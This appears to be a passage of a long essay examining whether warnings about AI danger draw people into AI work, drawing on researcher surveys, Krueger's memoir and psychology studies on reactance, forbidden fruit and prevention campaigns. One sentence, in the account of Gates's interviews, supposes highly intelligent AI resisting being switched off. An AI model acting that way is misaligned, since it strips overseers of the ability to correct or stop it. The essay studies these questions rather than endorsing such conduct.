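For *Optimists at Heart*, Cook (2022) wrote to 114 people who had written papers on AI for games and got 27 responses. He asked them to explain in their own words why they had written a recent paper before he showed them any list of motives, so that the list wouldn't influence their answers. About half mentioned personal interest in the topic, and nobody mentioned making money from it. When they later scored a list of motives out of five, personal interest scored highest (4.7) and commercialisation lowest (1.93). Cook suspects that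 some of them were shy about money, and he advises readers to treat the numbers as anecdotal.

He also read all the AI papers from a 2021 games conference to see what reasons their authors gave in print. They wrote about cutting costs, helping the industry and giving AI new abilities, and none mentioned personal interest. Researchers in the same small field gave a different sort of reason when answering a colleague's questionnaire.

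Cook's sample is also too small to pick up an uncommon motive. Suppose one AI researcher in fifty came to the field because of a warning. A random group of 27 would then have a 58% chance of including no such person. CSET's 254 respondents would include about five, but the survey gave them no way to report this motive.

### How many had heard the warnings?

Warnings about AI can attract only people who have come across them, so it helps to know how many AI researchers had heard such warnings. In February and March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers for the project *Interviews*. Gates chose 92 at random from people who had submitted papers to two leading machine-learning conferences, and the other five from recommendations.

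Of the 97 researchers, 76% had heard of AI safety in some form, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend. So roughly a quarter had submitted work to a top conference without ever hearing of AI safety, and Bostrom and Yudkowsky seem unlikely to have recruited them. Some may still have grown up on films about killer robots without knowing the term "AI safety".

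The other three quarters could have heard of it before or after they chose the field. Senior researchers were somewhat more likely than junior ones to have heard of safety and alignment, which is what you would expect if people learned about these topics at work. If warnings were a common way into AI, junior researchers should have known more about them, because they chose their field when the warnings were more prominent.

 

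In early interviews, Gates also asked a closely related question, "How did you come to work on this specific topic?" Only 22 of the interviews contain an answer, because Gates later dropped the question from the standard list. But 83 of the researchers agreed to share anonymised transcripts, so anyone could spend a weekend checking whether the answers mention danger. Twenty-two people are too few for a useful percentage, but even one clear case would be helpful.

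The interviews themselves gave the researchers a mild warning about AI. Gates presented arguments that highly intelligent systems would fail to do exactly what their designers intended and would resist being switched off. Five or six months later, 51% of those who replied to a follow-up email said the conversation had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. None of that 15% had said in the interview that they would be interested in working on alignment. Warnings can evidently affect people who already work in AI, but the interest people express when they hear a warning is a poor guide to what they do next.

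Other surveys measure how worried researchers are today. In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Of the 4,260 people who gave usable responses, 3,718 wrote an answer to this question. Only 3% named existential risk, meaning human extinction or something about as bad, and another 4% named alignment and control. Malicious use was the most common answer (10.6%), and slightly more people named hype (5.1%) than existential risk.

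Only 3% named the danger, which is decent evidence that warnings didn't bring in a very large part of the field, but it can't rule out a small effect. Some people who came to AI because of a warning may not have named the danger because they have since decided that it was exaggerated or that their own employer was managing it, and people who build AI for a living have some incentive to think so. Only 7.6% of the people invited started the survey. Most respondents (77%) worked at universities or research organisations, so we learn little about the frontier companies, where recruits would matter most.

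The answers also depend heavily on the question. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* discusses a poll in which the research group AI Impacts asked researchers for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent. Half of them put it at 5% or more. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, declined an invitation to take part after reading the questions, because he thought they promoted the idea of an existential threat. A survey about what drew people to AI would have the same problem. If "I was worried about human extinction" appears on a list of motives, some people who would never have thought of it themselves will tick it.

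*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts about their familiarity with safety research and how the arguments for it changed their views. The least worried experts tended to be the least familiar with the basic ideas. Perhaps the arguments persuade those who read them, or perhaps only worried people bother to read them. The survey doesn't show what first interested these experts in AI, because they could have formed their views long after they entered the field.

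### Novels and films

Many people first encounter dangerous AI in fiction, long before they hear of Bostrom. If frightening stories made some of them want to build it, then being attracted to AI by its dangers is at least psychologically possible.

Dillon and Jennifer Schaffer-Goddard talked to twenty AI researchers in the UK about their leisure reading for *Tell me what you read (or watch)* (Dillon, 2022). Fiction had encouraged some of them to enter the field. One traced an ambition to specialise in cognitive robotics largely to Isaac Asimov's robot stories and their heroine, Susan Calvin. Calvin is a robot expert who spends much of her time working out why robots have misbehaved, so at least one person read about machines going wrong and wanted to work on them. But Asimov's robots mostly mean well, and he wrote about them partly because he was tired of stories in which the robot destroys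 its maker.

*Frankenstein* and *The Terminator* came up too. The researchers said such stories sometimes influenced them, but that they also had to contend with the stories when explaining their work to the public, often by telling people how unrealistic they were. In *What AI researchers read*, Dillon and Schaffer-Goddard describe the project as a pilot study, and twenty people are too few to show how common any of this is.

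Santos, Silva and colleagues (2023) report a larger number in *A Survey of Beliefs and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*. Of their 121 respondents, 113 said science fiction had influenced their views of AI at least a little, and 16 said it had done so extremely. But they recruited respondents through their own contacts and Reddit, including its science fiction forums. They also asked only about opinions, and nearly everybody has opinions about AI without wanting to build it.

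Astronomy is a useful comparison because few people think it could destroy the world. Elizabeth Stanway, an astronomer at the University of Warwick, surveyed 239 people at a national astronomy meeting for *Evidencing the interaction between science fiction enthusiasm and career aspirations* (2022) and found that 93% liked or loved science fiction. According to Universe Today's *Science Fiction was an Inspiration for Many Professional Astronomers*, 69% said it had influenced their career or life choices.

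That 69% is weaker evidence that stories recruit scientists than it looks, because it doesn't show how many people loved the same stories and chose other careers. Stanway herself thinks astronomy and science fiction probably appeal to the same people because both are about understanding the universe. *Science Fiction in the Lives of Scientists and Engineers* concludes that the genre can influence career choices, but one scientist it quotes said that science fiction "kept me interested in science and astronomy", which suggests that the interest was already there. If a survey found that 69% of AI researchers credited *The Terminator*, we should discount it for the same reasons.

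### David Krueger's route into AI

The AI researcher David Krueger comes closest to the kind of person these surveys miss. In his memoir *Diary of a Doomer*, he writes that, as far as he knows, he was the second person to enter AI largely because he was worried about human extinction. He thought he was the first until he learned that Owain Evans, who had once supervised his internship, had done so a couple of years earlier. Krueger later initiated a statement on extinction risk that many leading AI scientists signed.

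When Krueger started at Reed College in 2007, he thought AI was pure science fiction. He then met a fan of Ray Kurzweil, whose book had also influenced Shane Legg, and came away convinced that creating AI would be the most important event in human history. He took the few related courses he could find and concluded that nobody had any idea how to build it. In 2009 he heard a five-minute talk on neural networks that appealed to him immediately, but it ended with the conventional view that they didn't work.

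By late 2012 he was giving up on becoming a professional musician and considering graduate school in any of seven subjects, from physics to sociology. While getting over a heartbreak, he watched an online course by Geoffrey Hinton and discovered that neural networks did work. He had thought human-level AI was probably at least a century away, but now it looked more like a couple of decades. That alarmed him, and within an afternoon he knew he had to join a deep-learning group. He began a master's degree at the University of Montreal in 2013.

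It is hard to say whether a warning recruited him. He got the idea that AI was important from an enthusiast. He seems to have worked out much of the danger himself, from a general gloom about how competition makes people do things that nobody wants. But he also knew that people in "obscure corners of the internet" were making similar arguments, and he thought the arguments were pretty good. He might well have gone to Montreal without those people, but without Hinton's course he could easily have become an economist. Yet if a survey had offered him a list of motives, he would presumably have ticked fear of extinction and been counted as someone the warnings had recruited.

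He would also be hard to classify by his work. He joined one of the world's best groups for making neural networks more capable, then spent the next decade trying to persuade his colleagues that they were in danger.

If Krueger's claim is even roughly right, very few people had entered AI out of fear of extinction by 2013. Before he arrived, he thought his new colleagues might have good reasons not to worry, might be looking forward to AI replacing humanity, or might never have thought much about it. He found that most had hardly thought about it. When he said over drinks that a superhuman AI would "eat the earth", they looked at him as if he were crazy. But he had kept his views to himself when he first arrived because he wasn't sure how people would react, and others may have done the same.

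None of this contradicts Nielsen's remark about Bostrom's influence, because *Superintelligence* came out a year after Krueger reached Montreal. Krueger remembers that the book annoyed virtually every AI researcher, and that his supervisor Yoshua Bengio, who now campaigns about the same risks, blamed the concern on people reading too much science fiction. But the book could still have attracted students who hadn't yet joined the field.

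### Students and the fall in enrolment

Those students have heard far more warnings than Krueger's generation did, yet enrolment in US computer science programmes fell in autumn 2026. If the warnings attracted large numbers of them, enrolment should have risen.

The fall in enrolment suggests that warnings are not causing a rush into computing, but we can learn very little else from it, because students may simply fear that AI will take the jobs they are training for. If talk of dangerous AI attracted 1,000 extra students while fears about jobs put off 20,000, enrolment would fall by 19,000, and nobody could detect the extra 1,000 from the total. The fall also doesn't show that warnings about extinction put students off. Those warnings are hard to separate from fears about jobs, since a student who hears that AI will soon outdo people at everything has heard both a warning about humanity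 and a reason not to train as a programmer.

Computer science enrollment is a poor measure of interest in AI, because a student who leaves for a new AI degree counts as a loss. Graduate numbers also depend on foreign students, who made up 108 of the 254 people in CSET's survey, so a change in visa rules could shift those numbers even if nobody changed their mind about AI.

Hirabayashi, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI*, asked students about both kinds of fear. They invited every Harvard undergraduate in spring 2024 and kept the 273 responses that passed a reading check. About 45% of these students worried that AI would hurt their career plans. The proportion was roughly the same for students aiming for technology, finance or public health, which is slight evidence against the theory that job fears drive people out of computing in particular. But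 the survey covered one unusual university more than two years before the drop in enrolment, and students' fears may have changed since.

One student in five said AI had affected which courses they took, but this figure doesn't separate opposite responses, such as taking up machine learning and giving up programming. About 40% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Agreement was more common among the 98 students who had taken a computer science class on AI than among the 175 who had not.

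We might expect the opposite if believing the warning put students off the subject. But the class may have persuaded them, or an interest in AI may have led them to both the class and the warnings. Some of the survey's authors belonged to a student AI safety group, and computer science students were over-represented, so the 40% may be a bit high. When students described their biggest concerns in their own words, 44 of the 134 answers were about job loss and nine were about extinction.

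### Why surveys of safety researchers can't settle it

There are better records of where people in safety work first came across the subject, because the groups that fund and train them want to know how to find more people. Much of the data is about effective altruism, a movement that many of them belong to. Its members most often say they first heard of the movement from someone they knew (17.9%) or from 80,000 Hours (15.8%), the careers charity whose podcast interviewed Berger. In one survey, 26% of those who supported work on AI and the long-term future had come to the movement through LessWrong, a forum that Yudkowsky founded, compared with 12% of all respondents.

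These people heard the warnings and then, for the most part, tried to make AI safer. Someone who read the same forum and went off to build AI as fast as possible has no reason to fill in a survey for safety researchers. Imagine that a book changes the careers of 100 readers, of whom 80 go into safety and 20 into capabilities. A survey of safety researchers finds 80 grateful readers. If the numbers were the other way round, it would find 20 equally grateful readers, and nothing in their answers would reveal the 80 who went to build AI. (Some people who train in safety also go on to work for the AI companies, which makes the line between the groups harder to draw.)

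A member of an online safety course informally asked others who already had a background in machine learning what had convinced them about AI safety. Three replied, and all named *Superintelligence* as a deep influence. The member left out a fourth person, who had become interested in safety before machine learning, for not fitting the criteria. That person's reply was the most interesting one for the question of whether warnings attract people to building AI, and its exclusion shows how easily such cases can be missed.

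Where people first heard about AI is also weak evidence of what led them to work on it. Krueger first heard serious talk of AI in a conversation in 2007, but he did nothing decisive about it until he saw a working neural network five years later. He would credit Kurzweil's fan if a survey asked only where he first heard about AI, but Hinton if it asked what made him apply to Montreal.

Memory makes this worse, because people know how their careers turned out and can fit their remembered motives to the result. A safety researcher may remember a book as the turning point because it helps explain their later career, while an engineer at an AI company may forget having read it. CSET's survey may show a similar effect. Respondents gave less weight to social impact when they recalled why they had taken a past job than when they described what would make a future one attractive. They may have thought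 of themselves as more idealistic than they had been, but the difference could also come from the question format, since they could choose only five factors for the past job and could rate every factor for the future one. Krueger does have old emails, from a 66-reply argument at Montreal in which Bengio took part. They show that Krueger was worried by then, but he had already been in the field for a year or more.

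### A survey that would do better

A useful survey would draw its sample from everyone who works on frontier AI, including company staff, and from people who seriously considered the field but chose something else. Otherwise it would count the people whom warnings attracted and miss those whom they put off. The invitation shouldn't mention risk. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) surveyed machine-learning researchers without naming the subject in the invitation, so that people with strong views would be no more likely than others to respond. The response rate was 21%, and the paper compared the 406 people who answered with 399 who had not.

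The questions might run roughly like this:

1. How did you come to work on AI? (In your own words, before any list appears.)
2. What else were you considering at the time, and how close did you come to doing it?
3. Which of these made AI more attractive to you, and which made it less attractive? (A list in random order, with pay, curiosity, a teacher, fiction, expected benefits and possible catastrophe on it.)
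4. In what year did you first hear a serious argument that AI could cause a catastrophe, and in what year did you decide to work on AI?

A random half of the respondents would see the list without catastrophe as an option. If that option mostly attracts people who would otherwise have ticked "curiosity" or "expected benefits", Dietterich's worry about leading questions is probably justified. Comparing the date respondents first heard the argument with the date they made their decision would rule out anyone who heard it only afterward. Asking for something written at the time, such as an application essay, would also help, although people write those to please their readers.

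Even then, respondents would be guessing about what they would have done without the warning. Researchers would do better to survey first-year students about what they have read and what they plan to do, then survey them again every year until they have jobs. They could then compare students who started with the same plans but differed in whether they later came across the warnings. If 2% of students who never came across the warnings went into frontier AI, and 2.5% of those who did, researchers would need about 20,000 students, split evenly between the two groups, to distinguish the difference reasonably clearly from chance.

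## Does calling something dangerous or forbidden make it more attractive?

Nobody seems to have run a survey like that, but psychologists have experimented on a related question for decades. They show some people a film, food or medicine with a warning and others the same product without one, then compare how much each group wants it. Choosing a film is a much smaller decision than choosing a career, so the results may not carry over to AI. But the experiments avoid a serious problem with asking researchers about their past. People who like dangerous ideas may seek out warnings about them, whereas in an experiment chance decides who sees the warning.

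A warning might attract people for two main reasons. They may want whatever someone is trying to keep from them, or they may take danger as a sign of power.

### Reactance

In 1966, the American psychologist Jack Brehm proposed the theory behind the first explanation. According to *A 50-year review of psychological reactance theory*, when something threatens or removes people's freedom to act in a certain way, they feel a drive to restore it. Brehm called this drive reactance.

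In this theory, a freedom is something specific that a person believes they can do. A 19-year-old who has been drinking legally loses one when the government raises the drinking age to 21. Almost nobody believes they can walk on the Moon, so a law against it shouldn't provoke reactance in most people. Brehm also expected people to react more strongly the more the freedom mattered to them.

People can restore a threatened freedom by doing the forbidden thing, wanting it more, watching somebody else do it, or getting angry with whoever made the rule. Psychologists call it a boomerang effect when a message moves people in the opposite direction from the one its author intended. But a programmer who responds to Yudkowsky's warnings by calling him a crank has asserted his freedom without working on AI, so reactance to a warning doesn't necessarily lead people to build it.

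There is fairly good evidence that forceful messages provoke reactance. *Message effects on psychological reactance* pools 33 studies from 2005 to 2024 and compares language that strongly threatens people's freedom, such as telling them they must do something, with gentler language. The correlation between forceful language and reactance was 0.20. The correlations with anger (0.21) and negative thoughts (0.17), which researchers often combine to measure reactance, were similar.

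A correlation of 0.20 is small. If half of a large group got the forceful version and half got the gentle one, about 58% of the first half would score above the whole group's midpoint on reactance, compared with 42% of the second.

These correlations also measure annoyance with a message, which is different from attraction to what it warns against. A smoker who resents a lecture may go on smoking as much as before, but not more.

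*Words that trigger* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) also looked at persuasion, because earlier findings on how reactance affects it were inconsistent. The paper pooled 35 studies of health messages, with 10,658 participants. According to PsyPost, the studies all concerned personal health, such as smoking and drinking, and the researchers excluded messages about helping other people, such as appeals for organ donation. This makes the results harder to apply to AI, because someone who builds a dangerous AI system puts everyone else at risk too.

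### Forbidden fruit and tainted fruit

To find out whether a warning attracts people to a product, researchers have to measure how much people want it. Psychologists call the two rival predictions the forbidden-fruit effect, in which a warning makes a product more attractive, and the tainted-fruit effect, in which it puts people off.

Brad Bushman and Angela Stack tested these predictions against each other in 1996, using descriptions of violent television films. Wren, in *Forbidden Fruit vs. Tainted Fruit*, summarises their three experiments. In the first, warning labels increased interest in the films, especially when the warning came from the US Surgeon General, the government's leading spokesperson on public health. Reactance theory predicts this because people feel more pressure to obey an authority, whereas the tainted-fruit theory predicts that the Surgeon General would be unusually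 good at putting people off. In the second experiment, warnings worked especially badly on people who agreed with statements like "if I am told what to do, I often do the opposite".

The third experiment is the most relevant to AI, because it compared warnings with plain information. An information label said the film contained some violence, and a warning label added "viewer discretion is advised". The warning attracted more interest. The extra words don't describe the film, so reactance is a natural explanation, although viewers might also infer that a film with a sterner label is more violent.

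Bushman (1998), in *Effects of Warning and Information Labels on Consumption*, tried the same comparison with cream cheese. He told 360 undergraduates that they were helping a consumer research project evaluate three cheeses, which got 90%, 64% and 0% of their calories from fat. A third of the students saw no labels, a third saw the fat content, and a third saw the fat content plus a warning that the Surgeon General had linked fatty food to heart disease. The students rated how much they wanted to taste each cheese, then chose one to eat on a small bagel.

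Students who saw the warning wanted the full-fat cheese slightly more than those who saw only the fat content, though the difference was not quite statistically significant. Students who saw no label wanted it at least as much as those who saw the warning. Seeing only the fat content made the cheese less appealing, and the warning seems to have undone this. Bushman's conclusion that warning people "only made them want to eat the fatty product more" is therefore misleading.

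When the students chose what to eat, both labels pushed them towards the lower-fat cheeses by about the same amount. So the warning worked, even though it apparently hadn't made them want the fatty one less. Gates found a similar gap between interest and action among AI researchers. Those who said they were interested in alignment were not the ones who later acted on it.

Marije Nije Bijvank and colleagues found a clearer forbidden-fruit effect in 2009, with video games. According to HealthDay, 310 Dutch children aged 7 to 17 rated descriptions of invented games with various labels. Children of all ages were more interested in games with restrictive age labels, and they preferred games with violence labels to games without them, especially the boys. Elly Konijn, one of the researchers, said in a Reuters Health story carried by Fox News that the more restrictive the age label, the more attractive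 the children found the game. Violence labels appealed more to children who tended to do the opposite of what adults told them.

An age label is close to a real prohibition because it specifies who isn't supposed to have the product. A 12-year-old who sees a "16" on a game learns that adults want to keep it from him. He also learns that it is probably bloodier than the games he is allowed to play, and he may want a bloodier game.

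In *Effects of Media Ratings on Children and Adolescents*, Gosselt, De Jong and Van Hoof (2012) suspected that these results came from artificial materials. Most earlier experiments had described a product in a sentence or a paragraph and made its label very conspicuous. Bushman and Stack printed theirs in capitals surrounded by asterisks. In another experiment, students saw a list of nine rock albums and learned that one was the only album British authorities had declared legally obscene. They ranked it higher than a control group did, but knew almost nothing else about it.

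Gosselt and colleagues showed 657 Dutch schoolchildren the full covers of real but obscure DVDs and games, with the official symbols in their normal size and place. They found no forbidden-fruit effect, even among the 270 children who scored above average for both rebelliousness and thrill-seeking. On a ten-point scale, the children gave an average of 6.00 to products with no age symbol, 6.02 to products labelled as suitable for their age, and 6.01 to products labelled for older children. Symbols for violence, sex and bad language lowered 9- to 11-year-olds' average rating from 6.45 to 6.12 but made no significant difference to teenagers' ratings.

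This experiment was large enough to detect an effect of the size that earlier ones had found. The researchers admit that some children may not have noticed the symbols on a busy cover. But the younger children must have noticed some of them, since the symbols put them off. A 1992 American experiment with real album covers also found that warnings about explicit lyrics made the albums less attractive.

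An earlier meta-analysis, by Bushman and Joanne Cantor in 2003, may explain some of the disagreement. Gosselt and colleagues report that it found labels put off children younger than about eight, attracted older children and young adults until about 22, and put people off again after that. The average effect was small for males (0.25) and practically zero for females (0.003). Many future AI researchers are young men when they choose their subject, so they might be more susceptible than most people. But the meta-analysis drew on many of the experiments whose materials Gosselt and colleagues criticised.

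So labeling a product as forbidden can probably make it more attractive when the label is conspicuous and people know little else about the product. When people have more information, it may outweigh this effect.

### Danger as a sign of strength

Reactance can't easily explain why plain information about danger would attract anyone, because information doesn't take away a freedom. But people may infer strength from danger. A patient might suppose that a medicine with alarming side effects must be doing something, and people who hear that a machine could end civilisation might likewise conclude that it must be very capable.

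Steinhart, Carmon and Trope (2013), in *Warnings of Adverse Side Effects Can Backfire Over Time*, found a pattern that looks like this. They showed smokers an advertisement for an unfamiliar brand of cigarettes, with or without a health warning, and asked how many packs they wanted to buy. Some smokers expected delivery within a day, and others expected it in three months. In another study, women saw an advertisement for an artificial sweetener and could order it either straight away or two weeks later. The average orders were:

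| Product and timing | With warning | Without warning |
|---|---|---|
| Cigarettes, delivery within a day | 0.75 packs | 3.00 packs |
| Cigarettes, delivery in three months | 5.16 packs | 0.87 packs |
| Sweetener, ordered straight away | 0.33 packages | 5.50 packages |
| Sweetener, ordered two weeks later | 2.92 packages | 0.80 packages |

At first the warnings put people off. But after a delay, or when delivery was set for much later, people who had seen the warning ordered more than people who hadn't. The researchers asked 23 marketing professors to predict how people's evaluations of the cigarettes would change over time, and most expected the opposite of what happened.

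The researchers' explanation is that people think about distant things more abstractly, so they remember the gist of a message and forget details such as side effects. But a warning also makes an advertisement seem more honest, because the advertiser has admitted a drawback, and that impression lasts. In their fourth study, men saw an advertisement for a hair-loss medicine, either with or without a warning about weight gain. Two weeks later, those who had seen the warning rated the medicine as more attractive (4.94 out of 7, against 3.35) and the advertisement as more trustworthy (4.88 against 3.35).

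These experiments only weakly support the idea that people read danger as strength. The researchers measured trust in the advertisement, and their analysis suggests that trust accounted for the effect. They didn't report asking whether anyone thought the medicine was more powerful or the cigarettes stronger.

The samples were also tiny. The cigarette study had 71 people in four groups, about 18 in each, and the orders varied so much that a few heavy smokers could have moved the averages a long way. Several important comparisons only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance, and a few narrowly missed it. Part of the reversal comes from people who saw no warning. Their average order of sweetener fell from 5.50 packages to 0.80 after two weeks, perhaps because they had forgotten about it. Researchers should repeat these studies with many more people before anyone relies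 on them.

### The affect heuristic

Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) found in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* that people tend to think a technology less useful after learning that it is risky. This is evidence against the idea that people generally take danger as a sign of strength. The researchers think people base their judgments of both risk and benefit on a general good or bad feeling about the technology. They named this shortcut the affect heuristic, after the psychologists' word for feeling.

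Researchers asked just over 200 students to rate the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives. The students then read a short passage about each and rated everything again. Each student read about only risks or only benefits. One passage on nuclear power described Chernobyl, radioactive waste and the possibility of turning the waste into weapons. Another described the industry's good safety record. Students who read about the safety record lowered their average rating of the risk from 7.48 to 6.61 out of 10 and raised their rating of the benefits from 5.25 to 6.02, although they had learned nothing new about the benefits.

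*Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain, with plans published in advance. Reading that a technology was risky lowered people's ratings of its benefits by about one point out of ten, and reading that it was safe raised them by about three quarters of a point. This is much better evidence than the cigarette and sweetener studies, and it goes against the idea that calling a technology dangerous makes it more attractive.

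The replication didn't confirm everything, though. People who read that a technology had few benefits didn't rate it as riskier. Efendic and colleagues also point out that neither experiment shows that feelings are the cause. People might reach the same answers by reasoning, or just take "risky" to mean "bad" and "beneficial" to mean "good".

These are averages, but Finucane and colleagues also counted individual responses. When a passage changed a student's rating of risk or benefit in the intended direction, the other rating moved the opposite way 45% of the time, as the theory predicts, and stayed the same 31% of the time. Both ratings moved together 23% of the time, so that a student might decide that nuclear power was both riskier and more beneficial. Some of this must be noise, because people don't give exactly the same number when they answer a question twice. But the danger may really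 have made a technology seem more beneficial to a few students.

In another experiment, Finucane and colleagues had 54 students rate the risks and benefits of 23 activities and technologies. When students had only 5.2 seconds for each rating, those who rated an item as riskier also rated it as significantly less beneficial for 13 of the 23 items. When they had unlimited time, this was true for only two items. People usually take time to choose a career, so the aversion that a warning creates may have weakened by the time they decide.

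People also have a sensible reason to expect risky things to be valuable. Finucane and colleagues observe that society tends to ban things that are very risky and have little benefit, so the very risky things that remain legal are usually useful. Someone who hears that AI could kill everyone, and then sees companies spending billions of dollars on it, may conclude that its benefits must be enormous, though the spending would be much of the reason.

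### Which conditions does a warning about AI meet?

Most warnings about AI don't forbid anything. A student who finishes Bostrom's *Superintelligence* is still free to apply to DeepMind. A warning that describes how people might lose control of AI is much more like the fat-content label on the cream cheese than the "16" age rating on a video game. Reactance is therefore a poor explanation for how the book could have recruited anybody.

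Campaigners who want to ban the building of superintelligence do threaten a freedom, but that freedom matters most to people who already build AI or had firmly planned to. If reactance theory is right, calls for a ban are more likely to strengthen these people's resolve than to attract a student who had never considered a career in AI. The builders Nielsen describes sneering at safety writers would fit this prediction, though they may just think the writers are wrong.

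The forbidden-fruit experiments also fit the idea that warnings attracted people more when AGI was obscure. Someone who heard a warning about AGI in 2005 had little else to go on, much like Bushman and Stack's students, who saw a brief description and a very conspicuous label. Today's students have more information besides the warning, so they are more like the Dutch children who saw a full DVD cover.

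A warning about AI meets the main condition for reading danger as strength, because to warn about AI is to claim that it is or will be extremely powerful. The nuclear experiments didn't test this, because the researchers could describe the dangers of nuclear waste without revealing anything about how much electricity a reactor makes. Describing AI's risks separately from its benefits is very hard, because anyone who learns about the risks also learns about AI's abilities.

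The affect heuristic may still make that person think less of AI. But participants in the original nuclear experiment and the American half of the replication rated benefits to society, and someone can easily think a field is bad for society but a very good place to work. To test for a recruitment effect, researchers would have to ask participants separately how powerful AI seems, how good it is for the world, and whether they would like to build it.

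The delayed effect that Steinhart and colleagues found might apply to warnings from company heads. When Altman says that AI could do enormous good and might also end humanity, he is promoting a product while admitting a drawback, as in the cigarette advertisement. His listeners may trust him more for admitting it, and many will choose a job months or years later. Yudkowsky, a campaigner, isn't promoting the product, and Steinhart and colleagues note that warnings may work differently when nobody has mentioned any benefits. Human extinction is also not really a side effect. People who remember only the gist of Yudkowsky's message will remember that AI might kill them.

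Bushman explains the difference between films and cheese by arguing that people often claim television violence harms others but not themselves, whereas nobody can easily claim that fat clogs only other people's arteries. AI looks more like cheese in this respect, because extinction would not spare the engineers. But the warnings usually blame the danger on people who build AI carelessly, so engineers can still apply them mainly to their competitors, as OpenAI's founders did.

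## When have prevention campaigns increased what they meant to prevent?

The experiments with films, cheese and cigarettes mostly involved small decisions, often made soon after reading a label. Governments, charities and companies have also spent years warning millions of people about drugs, crime and smoking, and some of them paid for careful evaluations. In a few well-known cases, the warnings seem to have moved people toward what they were meant to prevent.

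### The anti-drug advertisements

Between 1998 and 2004, Congress set aside more than $1.2 billion for the National Youth Anti-Drug Media Campaign, according to *ONDCP Media Campaign* (2006), a report by GAO, Congress's auditors. The campaign bought enough advertising for the average young American to see about 2.5 ads a week. Some ads taught teenagers how to turn down drugs, while others praised alternatives ("Soccer: My Anti-Drug") or described how drugs would hurt their grades.

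Congress also ordered an evaluation. Hornik, Jacobsohn and colleagues published the results in 2008, and *The Best Laid Plans* (Hornik and Jacobsohn, 2009) summarises them. Starting in 1999, interviewers visited 8,117 people aged 9 to 18 at home, returning up to three times by 2004. To keep their answers private, respondents heard most of the questions through headphones and answered on a touch-screen laptop. The laptop also played recent advertisements, and respondents reported how often they had seen each one.

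The researchers focused on young people who hadn't used marijuana. They checked whether those who remembered more advertisements in one round of interviews had different intentions in the next, about a year or more later. Among those who remembered fewer than four advertisements a month, 82.3% later said they would definitely not use marijuana in the next 12 months, compared with 78.4% of those who remembered 12 or more.

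In the full results, which Orwin, Cadell and colleagues (2006) report in *Evaluation of the National Youth Anti-Drug Media Campaign*, the gap in intentions came almost entirely from the first two rounds. It was also smaller, and not statistically significant, when the researchers measured exposure by the particular advertisements people recognised instead of by their general impression of how many they had seen.

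Over the whole campaign, teenagers who had seen more advertisements were not significantly more likely to start using marijuana. In one later period, after the campaign had switched to strong warnings about marijuana's consequences, they were more likely to start. But this result depended partly on an oddly low rate of starting among the teenagers who had seen the fewest advertisements, which the evaluators couldn't explain.

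The evaluators looked at six outcomes, two measures of exposure and four periods, which makes 48 comparisons. Seven were significant, all unfavourable to the campaign. Luck alone would produce two or three, probably not all in the same direction. The comparisons overlap, so the seven results aren't independent, but the pattern is hard to attribute to luck.

It is less certain that the advertisements caused it. Teenagers weren't randomly assigned to see them, and those who were becoming curious about marijuana may have paid more attention to advertisements about it. The researchers adjusted for many other differences, including friends' marijuana use, school performance and thrill-seeking, but they could have missed some.

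Other researchers have also reached more favourable conclusions. Scheier (2011) reports positive effects from the same campaign. Alvaro's 2013 study of 2,993 adolescents, reviewed in *Health education interventions to reduce cannabis and tobacco smoking-related harms*, found that cannabis users who liked the advertisements had cut down more a year later, though they may have liked them because they already wanted to cut down. Among non-users, liking the advertisements made no significant difference.

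So the campaign probably failed to reduce marijuana use, and it may have slightly weakened some teenagers' resolve to avoid it.

### Did the advertisements make marijuana seem normal?

Hornik and Jacobsohn suggest that the campaign accidentally gave teenagers the impression that drug use was common. A teenager who keeps seeing advertisements about how to refuse marijuana could reasonably conclude that many people are offering it, and if he wants to be like everybody else, that gives him a reason to accept.

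The survey gives this some support. Among non-users who recognised less than one advertisement a month, 62.7% said in the next round that few other kids regularly used marijuana, compared with 53.5% of those who recognised 12 or more. Only about 8% of Americans aged 12½ to 18 had actually used marijuana in the past month. The campaign's planners had proposed telling teenagers that most of their peers didn't use drugs, but Orwin and colleagues report that very few such advertisements ran during most of the campaign.

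The advertisements don't seem to have made marijuana itself more appealing. Teenagers who had seen more of them did not later have significantly better opinions of the drug, or significantly less confidence that they could refuse it. Reactance and forbidden fruit should both make people want the drug more, so this result fits them less well than it fits the idea that marijuana came to seem normal.

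Still, the evaluators thought of this explanation only after seeing the first unfavourable results. It also has the same weakness as the rest of the study, because a teenager whose friends have started smoking marijuana may both notice the advertisements and think that everybody is doing it.

A better test is to tell teenagers how few of their peers use drugs and see whether they use less. HIDTA (2024), a review from a US government programme against drug trafficking, cites several studies in which school and community campaigns corrected young people's exaggerated ideas about their peers' drug use, and drug use fell. So giving teenagers the impression that drug use is common might well increase it.

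### Scared Straight

In the 1970s, men serving life sentences in New Jersey began trying to scare teenagers out of crime. Children who had been in trouble, or seemed likely to be, visited the prison, where the inmates confronted them with often exaggerated stories of rape and murder. A 1979 television documentary reported that 16 of 17 young visitors had stayed out of trouble for three months, but it gave no figures for similar teenagers who hadn't visited a prison. More than 30 other places in the United States soon copied the programme.

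Petrosino, Turpin-Petrosino and colleagues (2013), in *Scared Straight and Other Juvenile Awareness Programs for Preventing Juvenile Delinquency*, found nine trials of such visits, with 946 participants. In eight, the researchers reported assigning young people at random either to visit a prison or to a comparison group, and in the ninth they used odd and even file numbers. Six of the trials give the proportion of each group that got into trouble afterwards:

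| Trial | Visited a prison | Did not visit |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan, 1967 | 43% | 17% |
| Illinois, 1979 | 17% | 12% |
| Virginia, 1981 (after six months) | 41% | 39% |
| Texas, 1981 (prison visit only) | 36% | 28% |
| New Jersey, 1982 | 41% | 11% |
| California, 1983 | 81% | 67% |

The visitors did worse in all six trials, although most were too small to be convincing alone. Petrosino and colleagues pooled these with a seventh trial, also from Michigan, which found almost no difference, and got an odds ratio of 1.72.

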